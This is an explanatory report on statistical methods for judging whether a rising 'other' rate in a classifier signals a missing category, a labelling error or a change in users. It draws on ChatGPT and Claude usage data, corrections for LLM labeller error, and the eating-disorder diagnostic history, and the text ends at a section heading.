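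They tested it by hiding half, two-thirds or three-quarters of the answers and predicting how many theorems appeared only in the hidden part. The predictions were close, but the test extrapolated to at most three times the observed data, while the totals in the table extrapolate to 100 times. Clearer instructions and more random sampling also raised the estimates, so each total depends on the prompt and settings as well as the model. An analyst who uses the method on conversations would predict the number of new categories in the next few months more reliably than the eventual total.

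*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses sample coverage to estimate how many different meanings a model's answers to one prompt could have. A model that gives many different answers is probably unsure, but a small sample misses some of them and makes the model look more certain than it is. The basic estimator divides the number of meanings seen by the sample coverage, which works best when all meanings are about equally likely. In the worked example, it would give 40 ÷ 0.988, or about 40.5 kinds, well below Chao1's 52. The paper proposes a hybrid estimator to address the limitations of simpler ones.

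*Forking* (2026) checks Good–Turing estimates against language-model data. The estimates give the chance that the next token is one that never followed a given context in the training text. They closely tracked how this chance varied with the number of times the context had appeared, but they were too low overall. An analyst might therefore trust Good–Turing more for comparing two samples than for estimating the exact share of new items.

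## What does a rising share of "other" show?

A rising "other" rate means a classifier is placing a larger share of items outside its named categories. This can be the first sign of a missing category, but a new classifier or a change in users can also raise the rate. Few organisations publish the rate over time. Anthropic's published figures showed no rise before it revised how it classifies Claude's use in June 2026.

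### The argument for watching "other"

The share of items labeled "other" takes little extra work to measure, because an analyst who labels items already has it. The analyst also doesn't have to guess what the taxonomy is missing. If people start using a chatbot for something nobody foresaw, the count for "other" can still go up.

Steady labelling errors also do less harm to a change than to a level. If t is the out-of-taxonomy rate, c the labeller's catch rate for true misfits and f its false rate, then:

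other rate = c × t + f × (1 − t)

If c and f stay the same from one period to the next:

change in other rate = (c − f) × change in t

With a catch rate of 60% and a false rate of 2%, a new use that makes up 1% of conversations raises the share labeled "other" by about 0.6 percentage points. The mistakes that were in "other" all along cancel out when two periods are compared, so the direction of a change can be right even when the level is badly wrong.

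The argument fails if the labeller misses most of the new conversations. If it recognises only 7% of them as misfits, like the weakest of Munot's models on legal cases, the same formula gives a rise of 0.05 points, which is too small to notice. The argument also fails if the labelling model is replaced, because that changes c and f, so the rate moves even if users do nothing new.

### OpenAI's "Other/Unknown" group

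Chatterji and colleagues sort their 24 categories of ChatGPT messages into seven groups. One group, "Other/Unknown", combines questions about the model itself, clear requests that are not on the list, and messages whose purpose is unclear. Only the clear but unlisted requests are direct evidence of a gap in the taxonomy. Questions about the model, such as "Who made you?", already have their own category, so the launch of a much-discussed model could prompt more of them and raise the group's share without any gap.

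The paper shows the group's share only in charts, but its text gives approximate figures for five of the other six groups. Subtracting them from 100% leaves an upper limit:

| Group | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking Information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical Help | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% |
| Self-Expression and Other/Unknown together | 7% | 11% |

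The last row grew by four points, and rounding could account for one or two of them. Self-Expression is a likely source of the rest. The share of messages that a separate classifier labeled as expressing views or feelings, without asking for information or action, rose from just under 8% to 13.8% over about the same year.

*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) offers its underlying data for download, so an analyst can track "Other/Unknown" month by month. The sample runs from July 2024 to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). OpenAI's data dictionary for the first version describes 100,000 messages a month, labelled with the same prompts as in the paper. OpenAI adds random noise to protect privacy, but by the dictionary's formula this would typically change a monthly count by fewer than 20 messages, a smaller effect than rounding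 to a tenth of a percentage point.

This series is good for its length and sample size, but it merges the three parts of the group. It also doesn't quite continue the paper's figures. The paper excluded users who gave an age under 18, while the dictionary describes a sample limited to accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which also excludes everyone who gave no age. Neither includes business accounts, and the newer data also exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a new use that began there would not appear.

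In the same release, OpenAI publishes the share of American messages for each work activity on a standard list of 332, but merges the rare activities into "Other IWA" (intermediate work activity). This category doesn't show gaps in the list, because every activity in it is already listed. It could grow just because a few listed activities became too rare to report separately.

### Anthropic's leftover 3% to 4%

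The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. As Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, explain, Anthropic has sorted conversations into five types of interaction since the first report. It groups the five into automation, where Claude does a task with little input from the user, and augmentation, where the user learns, gets feedback or works through a task with Claude. The published shares don't quite add up to 100%, and the remainder is the nearest thing to an other rate. Anthropic gives the shares for four samples from 2025:

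| Sample | Augmentation | Automation | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| March | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| August | 47% | 49% | 4% |
| November | 52% | 45% | 3% |

Both shares are rounded, so the remainder could be off by a point. For January, Appel and colleagues put augmentation at 56%, which would leave 3%. These figures show no clear change in the remainder over time, even though automation overtook augmentation and then fell behind again.

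More detailed counts, from a sample of a million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026, include an explicit "none" label for conversations that match none of the five types. In the United Arab Emirates, 145 of 4,704 conversations (3.1%) were labelled "none". This is close to the remainders above, but one country is weak evidence of the global rate.

The same counts include a second label, "not classified", which is easy to mistake for "other". In Andorra it covers 16 of 74 conversations (22%). But on a yes-or-no question about multitasking, Andorra has 64 "no" answers, 10 "not classified" and no "yes" answers. The ten were almost certainly "yes" answers, hidden because there were so few. Counting "not classified" as "other" would falsely suggest large gaps in the taxonomy for every small country.

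### Harm classifiers and incident databases

No maker of a harm classifier seems to publish the share of content labeled "other" over time. Classifiers like Llama Guard and the AILuminate benchmark have no "other" category to count.

Incident databases have no ready-made yearly series for "other" either, but an analyst could build one. The MIT scheme in the AI Incident Database allows "other" as a value, so the analyst could calculate its share of each year's incidents. The counts would be small. With 100 incidents a year, a rise from 4% to 5% would mean one more incident labeled "other".

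The other figures are single measurements, such as Wang's for benchmark papers and Paruchuri and colleagues' for health conversations. Each can serve as a baseline if somebody repeats the study with the same method.

### Is the rise bigger than chance?

A sample's other rate varies even when nothing has changed, so an analyst has to compare a rise with the variation that chance would produce. The usual test is:

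z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes, and p is the rate in both samples combined. A z above about 2 is conventionally significant.

Sample size affects how easily chance could explain a rise in "other" from 4% to 5%. With 10,000 items in each period, z is about 3.4, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in 1,500 comparisons. With 500 items in each period, the same rise means 25 items instead of 20, z is about 0.8, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 45% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting this rise requires about 6,700 items per period.

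The test assumes that items are independent, but conversations from the same account are not. A common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of conversations per account and r measures how strongly they resemble one another, from 0 to 1. If m is 10 and r is 0.2, 10,000 conversations carry as much information as about 3,600 independent ones. The z of 3.4 then falls to 2.0, which is barely significant.

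The mix of conversations also changes with the day of the week and the time of year. Anthropic found that personal use rises from around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier Economic Index reports each used a seven-day sample, which always includes one weekend. But a week in mid-April would still differ from a week in May because of tax season, and a large sample would make that difference look highly significant. Anthropic now samples continuously, which makes such swings easier to recognise.

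### Control charts

A control chart compares each period with a longer history instead of only with the one before. Walter Shewhart developed the method at Bell Labs in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing. The analyst takes the average rate p̄ over a stable baseline period and draws limits on either side of it:

p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

For the twelve-category monitor, which puts 3% of 10,000 weekly conversations in "other", the limits are about 2.5% and 3.5%. A jump from 300 conversations to 500, or 5%, would be far outside them. If the true rate stayed at 3%, the weekly share would fall outside the limits by chance about once in 370 weeks, or seven years.

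These limits are poor at catching small, lasting rises. A rate that settled at 3.3% could stay inside them for months. A cumulative sum chart is better at catching such rises. Each week the analyst adds the excess over 3%, minus a small allowance, to a running total that can't fall below zero. With an allowance of 0.1 percentage points, a week at 3.3% adds 0.2, so an alarm set to go off when the total passes 0.7 would do so in the fourth week. If the true rate stayed at 3%, these settings would give a false alarm less than once in ten years.

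Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million conversations a week, the ordinary limits would be 2.95% and 3.05%, so narrow that a school holiday could breach them. Even with OpenAI's 100,000 messages a month, a change of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant when the rate is near 5%. The usual remedy is to base the limits on how much the weekly rate varied in the past, including during holidays and other ordinary disturbances.

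The baseline also has to stay fixed. If the analyst recalculates the average from the latest three months each time, a use that grows slowly becomes part of the baseline. But the analyst needs a new baseline when the labelling model or the prompt changes.

### Watching many categories at once

Most analysts will want to chart the named categories as well, which makes false alarms more likely. The monitor has 13 labels, including "other". If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. The tests are not quite independent, because a rise in one label's share must lower others, but the chance is still about that high.

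Breaking the data down by country produces many more false alarms. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) has usable estimates of multimedia use for 126 countries in the second quarter of 2026. Tracking all seven topic groups in that many countries would mean 882 series and about 44 expected false alarms a quarter at the 5% level.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 13 labels, each result needs a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing changed) below 0.0038. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real changes.

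The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient, limiting the expected share of flagged results that are false to, say, 10%. The analyst sorts the 13 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/13 of 10%, the second with 2/13 of 10%, and so on. The analyst then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold and flags that result and all those before it. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.012 and 0.02 and the rest are above 0.1, this method flags three labels while Bonferroni's flags one. The more lenient method suits a search for gaps, since the next step is only to read some conversations. An analyst can also decide in advance that "other" is the main test and treat the rest as suggestions.

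### What is inside "other" matters more than its size

An other rate adds up unrelated things. Take two weeks in which the monitor puts 300 conversations in "other". The analyst clusters both weeks' conversations together, so that the clusters mean the same thing each week, then counts them separately:

| Cluster | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 120 | 70 |
| Garbled messages | 90 | 80 |
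| Chatbot discourages friendships | 5 | 75 |
| Everything else | 85 | 75 |
| Total | 300 | 300 |

A control chart of the total does not reveal this change, even though chance is very unlikely to explain a cluster that grows from 5 to 75, a rise of nearly eight standard errors. Conversely, if "other" grows from 300 to 500 conversations and the extra 200 have nothing in common, the rise is real but there is no recurring concept for a new category to describe.

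Clustering can also help when the sample is too small for the rate to be informative. In the example with 500 items per period, suppose 8 of the 25 later items are nearly identical and none of the 20 earlier ones resemble them. If the two periods were equally likely to contain such items, the chance of all eight falling in the later one would be 1 in 256. But the analyst picked this cluster because it looked striking, so the chance of finding a split like this is higher, perhaps 4% if there were ten clusters to choose from. The evidence is suggestive at best, but the analyst can read all eight conversations in a few minutes.

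The analyst should also count how many accounts the conversations come from, because 75 conversations from one account may be a single user running a script. The same number from 70 people probably indicates a new behaviour.

### Why a flat rate is weak reassurance

When total usage grows, the number of "other" messages can rise even if their share stays constant. ChatGPT users sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a year later. If 1% had been "other" throughout, the number of such messages would have risen from 4.5 million to 26 million a day. New kinds of messages that don't fit the taxonomy can also replace old ones without changing the share, as in the table above, and many are never counted as "other" because they are assigned to a named category.

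A good taxonomy would also produce a flat rate of "other". Multimedia was the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT in the first half of 2026 and reached 7.8% of messages, up from 2% in July 2024. OpenAI's list already had categories for creating and analysing images, so there was no reason for this growth to raise the rate of "other". But the list also has a category for generating or retrieving any other media, including audio and video. If people began using ChatGPT for a kind of video nobody had anticipated, those messages would go into that category, and the rate of "other" would stay just as flat.

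### The new classifier of June 2026

Anthropic's June 2026 report is a useful test because it gives a reason for the revision. A year earlier, people mostly used Claude by chatting with it. Claude Code and Cowork had since grown quickly, and more sessions were long tasks that Claude carried out with tools. Chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used Claude, so Anthropic added a classifier that labels each conversation by its main output, using more than 30 types.

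The classifier found an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

The available figures did not signal this change. The share of conversations that fitted neither automation nor augmentation stayed at 3% to 4% throughout 2025. The share of "directive" conversations, in which a user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, would have been a more promising signal. It rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, but fell to 32% by November. Someone tracking it in November would have concluded that delegation was declining, about half a year before Anthropic revised its methods because of agents.

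The share of conversations labeled "other" could hardly have revealed this gap, because it can only reveal missing values on a dimension that the classifier already records. The old classifier recorded how the user and Claude worked together, but not what the conversation produced. Its "directive" label fits a user who wants a finished website as well as one who wants a paragraph translated, so neither conversation would be labeled "other".

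The 2025 shares also cover only the chat product, Claude.ai, and part of the growth was in other products. In the June 2026 report, the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post or article contained a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork. A sample of chats could not have shown that difference, however accurate the classifier. Anthropic could see the growth of Claude Code and Cowork from traffic, without labelling any conversations.

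The 7% of conversations without an identified output does not continue the old series, because it measures something different and comes from a different mix of products and a different sampling method. Some of these conversations may have produced nothing, which is different from producing an output that is missing from the list. To use the new classifier to detect gaps in the list, an analyst would need a separate count of outputs that fit none of the types, starting from a baseline in 2026.

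## Is it a missing category, a classifier error or a change in the users?

When the share of items in "other" rises, an analyst can estimate how much of the rise comes from the classifier and how much from a changing mix of users. Whatever is left may come from a missing category, but somebody has to read the items to confirm it. Each explanation has its own test:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
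|---|---|---|
| Classifier error | Re-label a fixed set of old conversations | The labels change although the conversations haven't |
| Composition change | Compare the same groups, or the same people, over time | The rate within each group stays flat |
| Missing category | Have two people sort the items in "other" | Both find the same recurring kind |

All three explanations can be true at once, so a positive result on one test doesn't make the others unnecessary. It makes sense to test the classifier first, because the test for a change in the users relies on its labels.

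### Re-running the labeller on a frozen set

A frozen set is a fixed collection of conversations with fixed labels assigned by people. The analyst runs the labelling model on it every month, and again after any change to the model or the prompt. If the model's labels differ from those of earlier runs by more than they differ between two runs on the same day, the labeller has changed.

The set has to contain many conversations that fit a named category. Suppose the labeller used to send 3% of these to "other" by mistake and now sends 5%. With 100 such conversations, mistakes would rise from three to five, which could easily be chance. A rise from 30 to 50 with 1,000 conversations is much less likely to be chance.

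The test should cover the whole process, including any code that tidies up the labels. In *AraCrypto-ML* (Bessghaier, Rouine and colleagues, 2026), an Arabic language model called Fanar labelled 10,000 Facebook posts about cryptocurrency. Each post could get one or more of five named categories, such as market commentary or warnings, or else "Other/Unclear". Fanar labelled 10.5% of posts "Other/Unclear", but it also gave almost half of these a named category, which the instructions forbade. A one-line rule removed "Other/Unclear" from those posts, and the rate fell to 5.6%. A company that added such a rule between two monthly measurements could see its "other" rate nearly halve even if the model and the users hadn't changed.

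A frozen set can't show how the labeller handles slang, languages or uses that appeared after the set was assembled, so researchers also need to audit recent conversations.

### Auditing "other" and the named categories

An audit of "other" alone finds items that the labeller put there by mistake, but not items that belong in "other" and were put in a named category. Suppose the labeller puts 800 of 10,000 conversations, or 8%, in "other". People read 200 of the 800 and judge that 132 fit no named category. They also read 200 of the remaining 9,200 and find 8 that belong in "other". Scaling up both samples gives 528 conversations that the labeller correctly put in "other" and 368 that it missed, so the true rate is about 9%.

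Most of the uncertainty comes from those eight conversations. By the Wilson formula, 8 out of 200 is compatible with a true share between about 2% and 8%, and each percentage point represents 92 missed conversations. The true rate could therefore be from about 7% to 12%. If the analyst has time to read more conversations, they should come from the named categories.

In the same audit, the labeller's catch rate (sensitivity) is about 0.6 and its false rate is 3%. Its specificity is 1 minus the false rate, or 0.97.

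### The Rogan–Gladen correction

People can't audit thousands of conversations every week, so analysts often carry the error rates from one audit over to other periods. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula for this in 1978, for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for language models. It is the same as the earlier correction for samples re-labelled with a "none" option, with the false rate written as 1 − specificity. With an observed rate of 8%, a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.97, the true rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.57, or 8.8%.

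Suppose an update to the labelling model lowers its specificity to 0.95. The true rate is still 8.8%, but the observed rate rises to 9.8%. With samples of 10,000, an analyst using an ordinary significance test would conclude that the true rate had risen. Correcting the observed rate with the old specificity increases the error, giving an estimated true rate of 12.0%. The frozen set is useful mainly because it can reveal such a change before the analyst applies the formula.

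The correction can be small even when the labeller makes many mistakes. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. In a test set, the classifier caught 52 of 63 flawed add-ons and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 sound ones. It flagged 26.1% of add-ons in the study, and the corrected rate was 26.5% because the misses and false alarms almost cancelled out. If the same classifier had flagged only 8% of add-ons, false alarms would have far outnumbered misses, and the corrected rate would be about 3%.

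Bessghaier and colleagues applied the correction to "Other/Unclear". On 1,000 posts that people had labelled, Fanar identified 43 of the 77 that belonged in the category and wrongly added 18 others. Correcting for these errors raised the category's estimated rate from 5.6% to 6.8%, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 9.3%.

The result depended more on whose labels the researchers treated as correct. Two people had labelled the posts independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The corrected rate is 13.1% if the first person's labels are the standard and 5.2% if the second person's are. The two agreed only moderately on "Other/Unclear" (Cohen's kappa of 0.46), and no formula can recover a true rate when people disagree about what counts. Twelve of the 77 posts were in that category because the third person could not decide on a label, so they are "unclear" rather than "other".

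### When the correction fails

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction works badly when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If a labeller sends 7% of misfits and 3% of everything else to "other", the formula's denominator is 0.04, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the observed rate becomes an error of 2.5 points in the corrected rate.

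It also fails when misfits are rare. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.97, an observed rate of 2% would give an estimated true rate of −1.8%. This means the labeller is making fewer false alarms than the audit suggested.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) faced this problem in searching police crash reports for harm to pregnant women and fetuses, which occurs in about one report in a thousand. At that rate, a classifier with a specificity of 0.99 produces about ten false alarms for every true case. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that a first screen had selected, where the apparent rate was about a thousand times higher, and separately estimated what the screen had missed. An analyst could do the same for a suspected new harm by first searching for likely conversations and correcting the count only among those.

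If a labeller never uses "other", its labels can't be corrected to estimate how often "other" applies. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about AI judges that check how other AI systems handle transactions: if the judge flags nothing, only independent human labels can put any limit on the true rate.

Comparing two corrected rates takes even more human labels, because both are uncertain. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), each side of a comparison was corrected using 48 labelled examples, and the difference could still be anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points. With an audit that small, an analyst could not tell whether the "other" rate had gone up or down.

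An alternative is to start from a recent audit and use the labeller only to adjust it:

true rate ≈ human rate in the audit + λ × (labeller's overall rate − labeller's rate in the audit)

Here λ is a weight that the analyst chooses to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people put 9% of a random sample in "other", while the labeller puts 7.5% of that sample and 8% of all conversations there. With λ = 1, the estimate is 9.5%. This method needs a new audit for each period. Rogan–Gladen can reuse an old one, but this is safe only if the labeller's error rates have stayed the same, which is often in doubt.

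### Kitagawa's decomposition

Once the labeller's part is known, the analyst can ask whether the mix of users has changed. Suppose 4% of old users' conversations and 12% of new users' conversations fall in "other", and new users' share of conversations grows from 10% to 40%:

| | Old users | New users | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% of conversations, at 4% | 10% of conversations, at 12% | 4.8% |
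| After | 60% of conversations, at 4% | 40% of conversations, at 12% | 7.2% |

The overall rate rises by half, although neither group has changed its behaviour.

In practice, the mix and the behaviour usually change together. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate them in 1955. For each group, let w be its share of conversations and r its "other" rate, with 1 for the earlier period and 2 for the later one. Adding up over the groups:

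change in overall rate = Σ (w₂ − w₁) × (r₁ + r₂)/2 + Σ (r₂ − r₁) × (w₁ + w₂)/2

The first sum is the change due to the mix, and the second is the change within groups. In the table, these are 2.4 points and zero. If the new users' rate had also risen from 12% to 14%, the overall rate would have reached 8.0%. Of that 3.2-point rise, 2.7 points would have come from the mix and 0.5 from the new users' behaviour.

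Even when the change in the mix of users explains the whole rise, the 12% rate of "other" among new users may come from a category that was missing all along. That gap was easy to overlook when new users' "other" conversations made up 1.2% of the total, but they now make up 4.8%.

A high rate of "other" in one group can also be a classifier error. If new users write in a language that the labeller handles poorly, it may put more of their ordinary conversations in "other". The analyst therefore has to measure error rates separately for each group. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did not do this for pairs of human reviewers when it corrected an AI judge's estimates of how often two reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. It applied error rates from comparisons that involved AI reviews to the human pairs too. The paper calls the assumption that these rates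 carry over plausible but untested.

The decomposition also covers only the groups that the analyst recorded. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) compared subsets of three public collections of chatbot conversations, matched on their mix of topics, tasks, kinds of follow-up and lengths. A simple classifier that saw only the users' messages could still tell which of two collections a conversation came from 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 79% to 86% before the matching and 50% by guessing. Some of this accuracy probably reflects how people gathered and filtered the collections, but two sets of conversations can look the same in a taxonomy and still differ a great deal.

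An analyst can apply the method by training a classifier to tell one month's conversations from the next. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the conversations have probably changed little, and a jump in "other" more likely comes from the labeller. But the method is poor at detecting rare changes. A new harm in 2% of the later month's conversations would raise the best possible accuracy only from 50% to 51%.

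### Following the same users over time

Following the same people over time is a more direct way to rule out a change in the users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could do this because each participant in their four-country study had donated a complete ChatGPT history. They classified conversations as asking for information, doing a task, or expressing emotions, statements or reflections. Expressive conversations had grown from a few percent to roughly a fifth of the total, but this could have happened just because more expressive people had joined.

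For 449 long-term users, the researchers compared the first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months apart. The expressive share rose within users by an average of 13.7 percentage points (95% interval 12.0 to 15.3). It rose for 81% of users, and the average rose in all four countries. The expressive shares of people who started in 2022 or 2023 and those who started in 2024 rose almost in parallel, differing by an average of only 2.7 points.

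This is strong evidence against a composition change, at least among people who kept using ChatGPT, but it doesn't cover those who tried it for a month and left.

Classifier error is harder to rule out. When one of the researchers checked 194 conversations by hand, the classifier had found 78% of the expressive ones, but only 35% of those it labelled expressive were. The same classifier labelled the whole period, so a change of classifier cannot explain the rise. But if people had started to add more personal detail to ordinary requests, the classifier could have mislabelled more of those requests as expressive. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore treat the expressive share as an upper limit.

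There may also be a missing category. One researcher read 400 of the expressive conversations and found that almost all also contained a request. For example, a user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. The researchers call this combination "disclosure plus request", and a scheme that allows only one main purpose per conversation has no category for it. The classifier's low precision may result from that gap. But only one person read the conversations, so it's unclear whether a second reader would have picked out the same ones.

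### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Reading conversations is slow, so it would help to measure a new category from unlabelled data. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, worked out when this is possible. Under label shift, the shares of the categories change but the items within each category look the same. In their example, diseases become more or less common but keep their symptoms. The researchers also allowed for a previously unseen class, such as COVID-19 when it first appeared.

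Suppose a monitor with no "other" option puts new conversations about emotional dependence under self-harm. In last year's human-labelled data, 20% of self-harm conversations mentioned a crisis hotline. This month, 16% of the conversations in the category do. At least three accounts fit these figures:

| What is true of this month's conversations | Share that is new |
|---|---|
| The new kind never mentions a hotline | 20% |
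| The new kind mentions a hotline 10% of the time | 40% |
| There is no new kind, but self-harm conversations mention hotlines less often | 0% |

The label shift assumption rules out a change in the users. Under that assumption, 20% is the minimum, because if some of the new conversations mention hotlines, it would take more of them to bring the figure down to 16%. To choose between a missing category and a classifier error, the analyst has to know something about conversations that nobody has labelled yet.

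Garg and colleagues prove that this problem is general. The size of the new class can be recovered only if there is some range of inputs where the new class never appears and the known classes can be told apart. That condition is not always enough, but it is if each known class also has some inputs that no other class produces, as self-harm does with hotlines in the table's first row.

Their method, PULSE, looks for such inputs among those a classifier scores highest. It first estimates the relative sizes of the known classes, then adjusts the old data to match and measures how much of the new data is left over. A simpler approach estimates each known class separately and subtracts the total from 100%. Each estimate tends to be slightly too high, so with many classes the errors add up and the new class's share comes out much too low. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the simpler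 approach was off by 30 percentage points in estimating the new class's share, and PULSE was off by 8.

Across seven datasets, PULSE's average error was between 1 and 8 points. This is good when the unseen class makes up 22% to 64% of the data, as it did in these experiments, but the error could hide a new harm that appears in only 5% of conversations. A new harm that closely resembles self-harm may also get some of the highest self-harm scores, which would violate the method's main assumption. The experiments test that assumption only weakly, because the researchers created the shifts themselves by hiding classes and changing the proportions of the rest.

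### Can two people recognise the same new kind?

To confirm a missing category, the analyst has to show that some of the items in "other" belong together, that they keep appearing, and that people can recognise them from a description. One way to do this has four steps:

1. Take the audited items that really fit no category, including any found under named categories, and group the ones that resemble each other.
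2. Write a definition of the most promising group in a sentence or two.
3. Give the definition to two people who did not write it. Have them label a fresh sample independently, with ordinary conversations from the nearest named categories mixed in.
4. Count how many weeks and how many accounts the matching conversations come from.

Suppose the two people label 200 conversations. They agree that 36 match the definition and 150 don't, and they disagree on the other 14, with each saying yes to seven. Cohen's kappa is then 0.79, which is good evidence that the group is a recognisable kind. A kappa near 0.4 would suggest that the definition is vague or that the group has little in common. The fresh sample matters because almost any set of leftover conversations contains a few that look alike, and a definition written to fit those few will fit them well.

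The labeller's mistakes are worth grouping too. Fanar misclassified 34 of the posts that people had labelled "Other/Unclear", 12 of them as warnings. These 12 typically reported a theft or a fraud conviction. The human labellers had reserved the warning category for posts that warn the reader directly, and put news about other people's losses in "Other/Unclear". Bessghaier and colleagues count these posts as model errors, but the posts could also be a sign that the taxonomy needs a category for crime news or a broader definition of a warning.

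Items that fit no category in a taxonomy are often not a new type. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, found that 161 of 2,521 published attacks on language models fitted no leaf of their taxonomy. They reviewed the 161 and found no new type of attack.

### Dividing one rise among the three explanations

One example is the twelve-category monitor's rise from 3% to 5%. Suppose the company switched labelling models between the two weeks, and home users' share of the 10,000 flagged conversations grew from a sixth to a quarter.

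The analyst first has the new model re-label the earlier week. It puts 4% in "other", where the old model put 3%, so one point of the two-point rise comes from the switch. The analyst then splits the remaining point using the new model's labels for both weeks:

| | Home users' share | Home users' rate | Business users' rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier week | 1/6 | 9% | 3% | 4% |
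| Later week | 1/4 | 11% | 3% | 5% |

By Kitagawa's formula, 0.58 points come from the larger share of home users and 0.42 from the change in their behaviour. The new labeller therefore accounts for 100 of the 200 extra conversations in "other", the mix of users for about 58 and changed behaviour for about 42.

The new model may put more conversations in "other" because it makes more mistakes, or because the old model forced conversations that fit no category into a named one. Human labels for a sample of the conversations on which the two models disagree would show which. For the rest of the rise, the best place to look for a missing category is the 275 home-user conversations in the later week's "other", because the change in the mix of users and the change in behaviour both raised that number.

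## Did catch-all counts predict revisions of older classifications?

Catch-all categories grew large before the revision of two much older classifications, one of mental disorders and one of race and ethnicity. In both, the counts showed roughly where people didn't fit, but the revision took years and the counts didn't determine what to change. In a third classification, of gene functions, the best predictors of new categories had little to do with items that didn't fit the existing ones.

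The first two cases are famous partly because their catch-alls were so large. They therefore can't show how often a large catch-all leads to a revision. That would require counting the large catch-alls that nobody revised.

### When most patients were "not otherwise specified"

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) has included residual diagnoses since its third edition in 1980, because no list covers every patient. Under DSM-IV (1994), a patient with an eating disorder had anorexia nervosa, bulimia nervosa or "eating disorder not otherwise specified" (EDNOS). EDNOS had no criteria of its own and covered every other clinically serious eating disorder.

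Fairburn and Bohn (2005), in *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)*, combined four samples totaling 675 adult outpatients. EDNOS accounted for 60.0% of them, bulimia for 25.5% and anorexia for 14.5%. EDNOS was the most common diagnosis in every sample, at 50.3% to 70.5%. Patients with EDNOS were about as ill as the others. Fairburn and Bohn concluded that something must be wrong with a scheme whose most common category is the residual one.

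The 60% included two kinds of patients. Some narrowly missed a threshold, for example because they weighed slightly too much for a diagnosis of anorexia or binged less than the twice a week required for bulimia. Others had features of both disorders in a combination that fit neither diagnosis. Looser criteria would help the near misses, but the mixed cases needed a new category, so the percentage alone could not show how to revise the classification. Fairburn and Bohn thought most cases were mixed, and when they tried looser criteria on their own data, EDNOS shrank only modestly. They proposed a new diagnosis of "mixed eating disorder" and, in the longer term, a single diagnosis for all eating disorders.

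The fifth edition, DSM-5 (2013), adopted neither proposal. It loosened the criteria, for example by no longer requiring that patients with anorexia had stopped menstruating. It also gave a separate diagnosis to binge eating disorder, in which people binge repeatedly without the extreme weight control seen in bulimia. According to *An update on the prevalence of eating disorders in the general population*, DSM-IV had counted this condition under EDNOS and described it in an appendix.

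The residual category then shrank. In Australia, *A retrospective study of the impact of DSM-5* applied the new criteria to a sample of patients. Anorexia diagnoses rose by 25.2% and EDNOS fell by 23.5%, mostly because of the change to the menstruation criterion. Studies in America, Portugal, Sweden and Japan found falls of 17.0% to 22.1%. The Australian fall would reduce Fairburn and Bohn's 60% to about 37% if it is in percentage points, or 46% if it is a relative change. Both results are rough because the patients were different, but the catch-all would still be large.

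The new criteria didn't shrink the residual group in every sample. *Do DSM-5 Eating Disorder Criteria Overpathologize Normative Eating Patterns* found that among 100 people with obesity, 18% had a residual eating disorder under DSM-IV and 21% under DSM-5. The researchers had already counted binge eating disorder separately under DSM-IV, so making it an official diagnosis could not reduce the residual group.

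This revision was partly meant to shrink the residual category, according to *Feeding and eating disorders in the DSM-5 era*. But DSM-5 came eight years after Fairburn and Bohn's paper and 19 years after DSM-IV. An analyst in 2005 could reasonably have predicted that the eating disorder criteria would change, but not when. The count would also have been a poor guide to which diagnosis would be added, since binge eating disorder made up at most about a sixth of EDNOS cases in the samples that included it.

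### "Some Other Race" becomes the second-largest group

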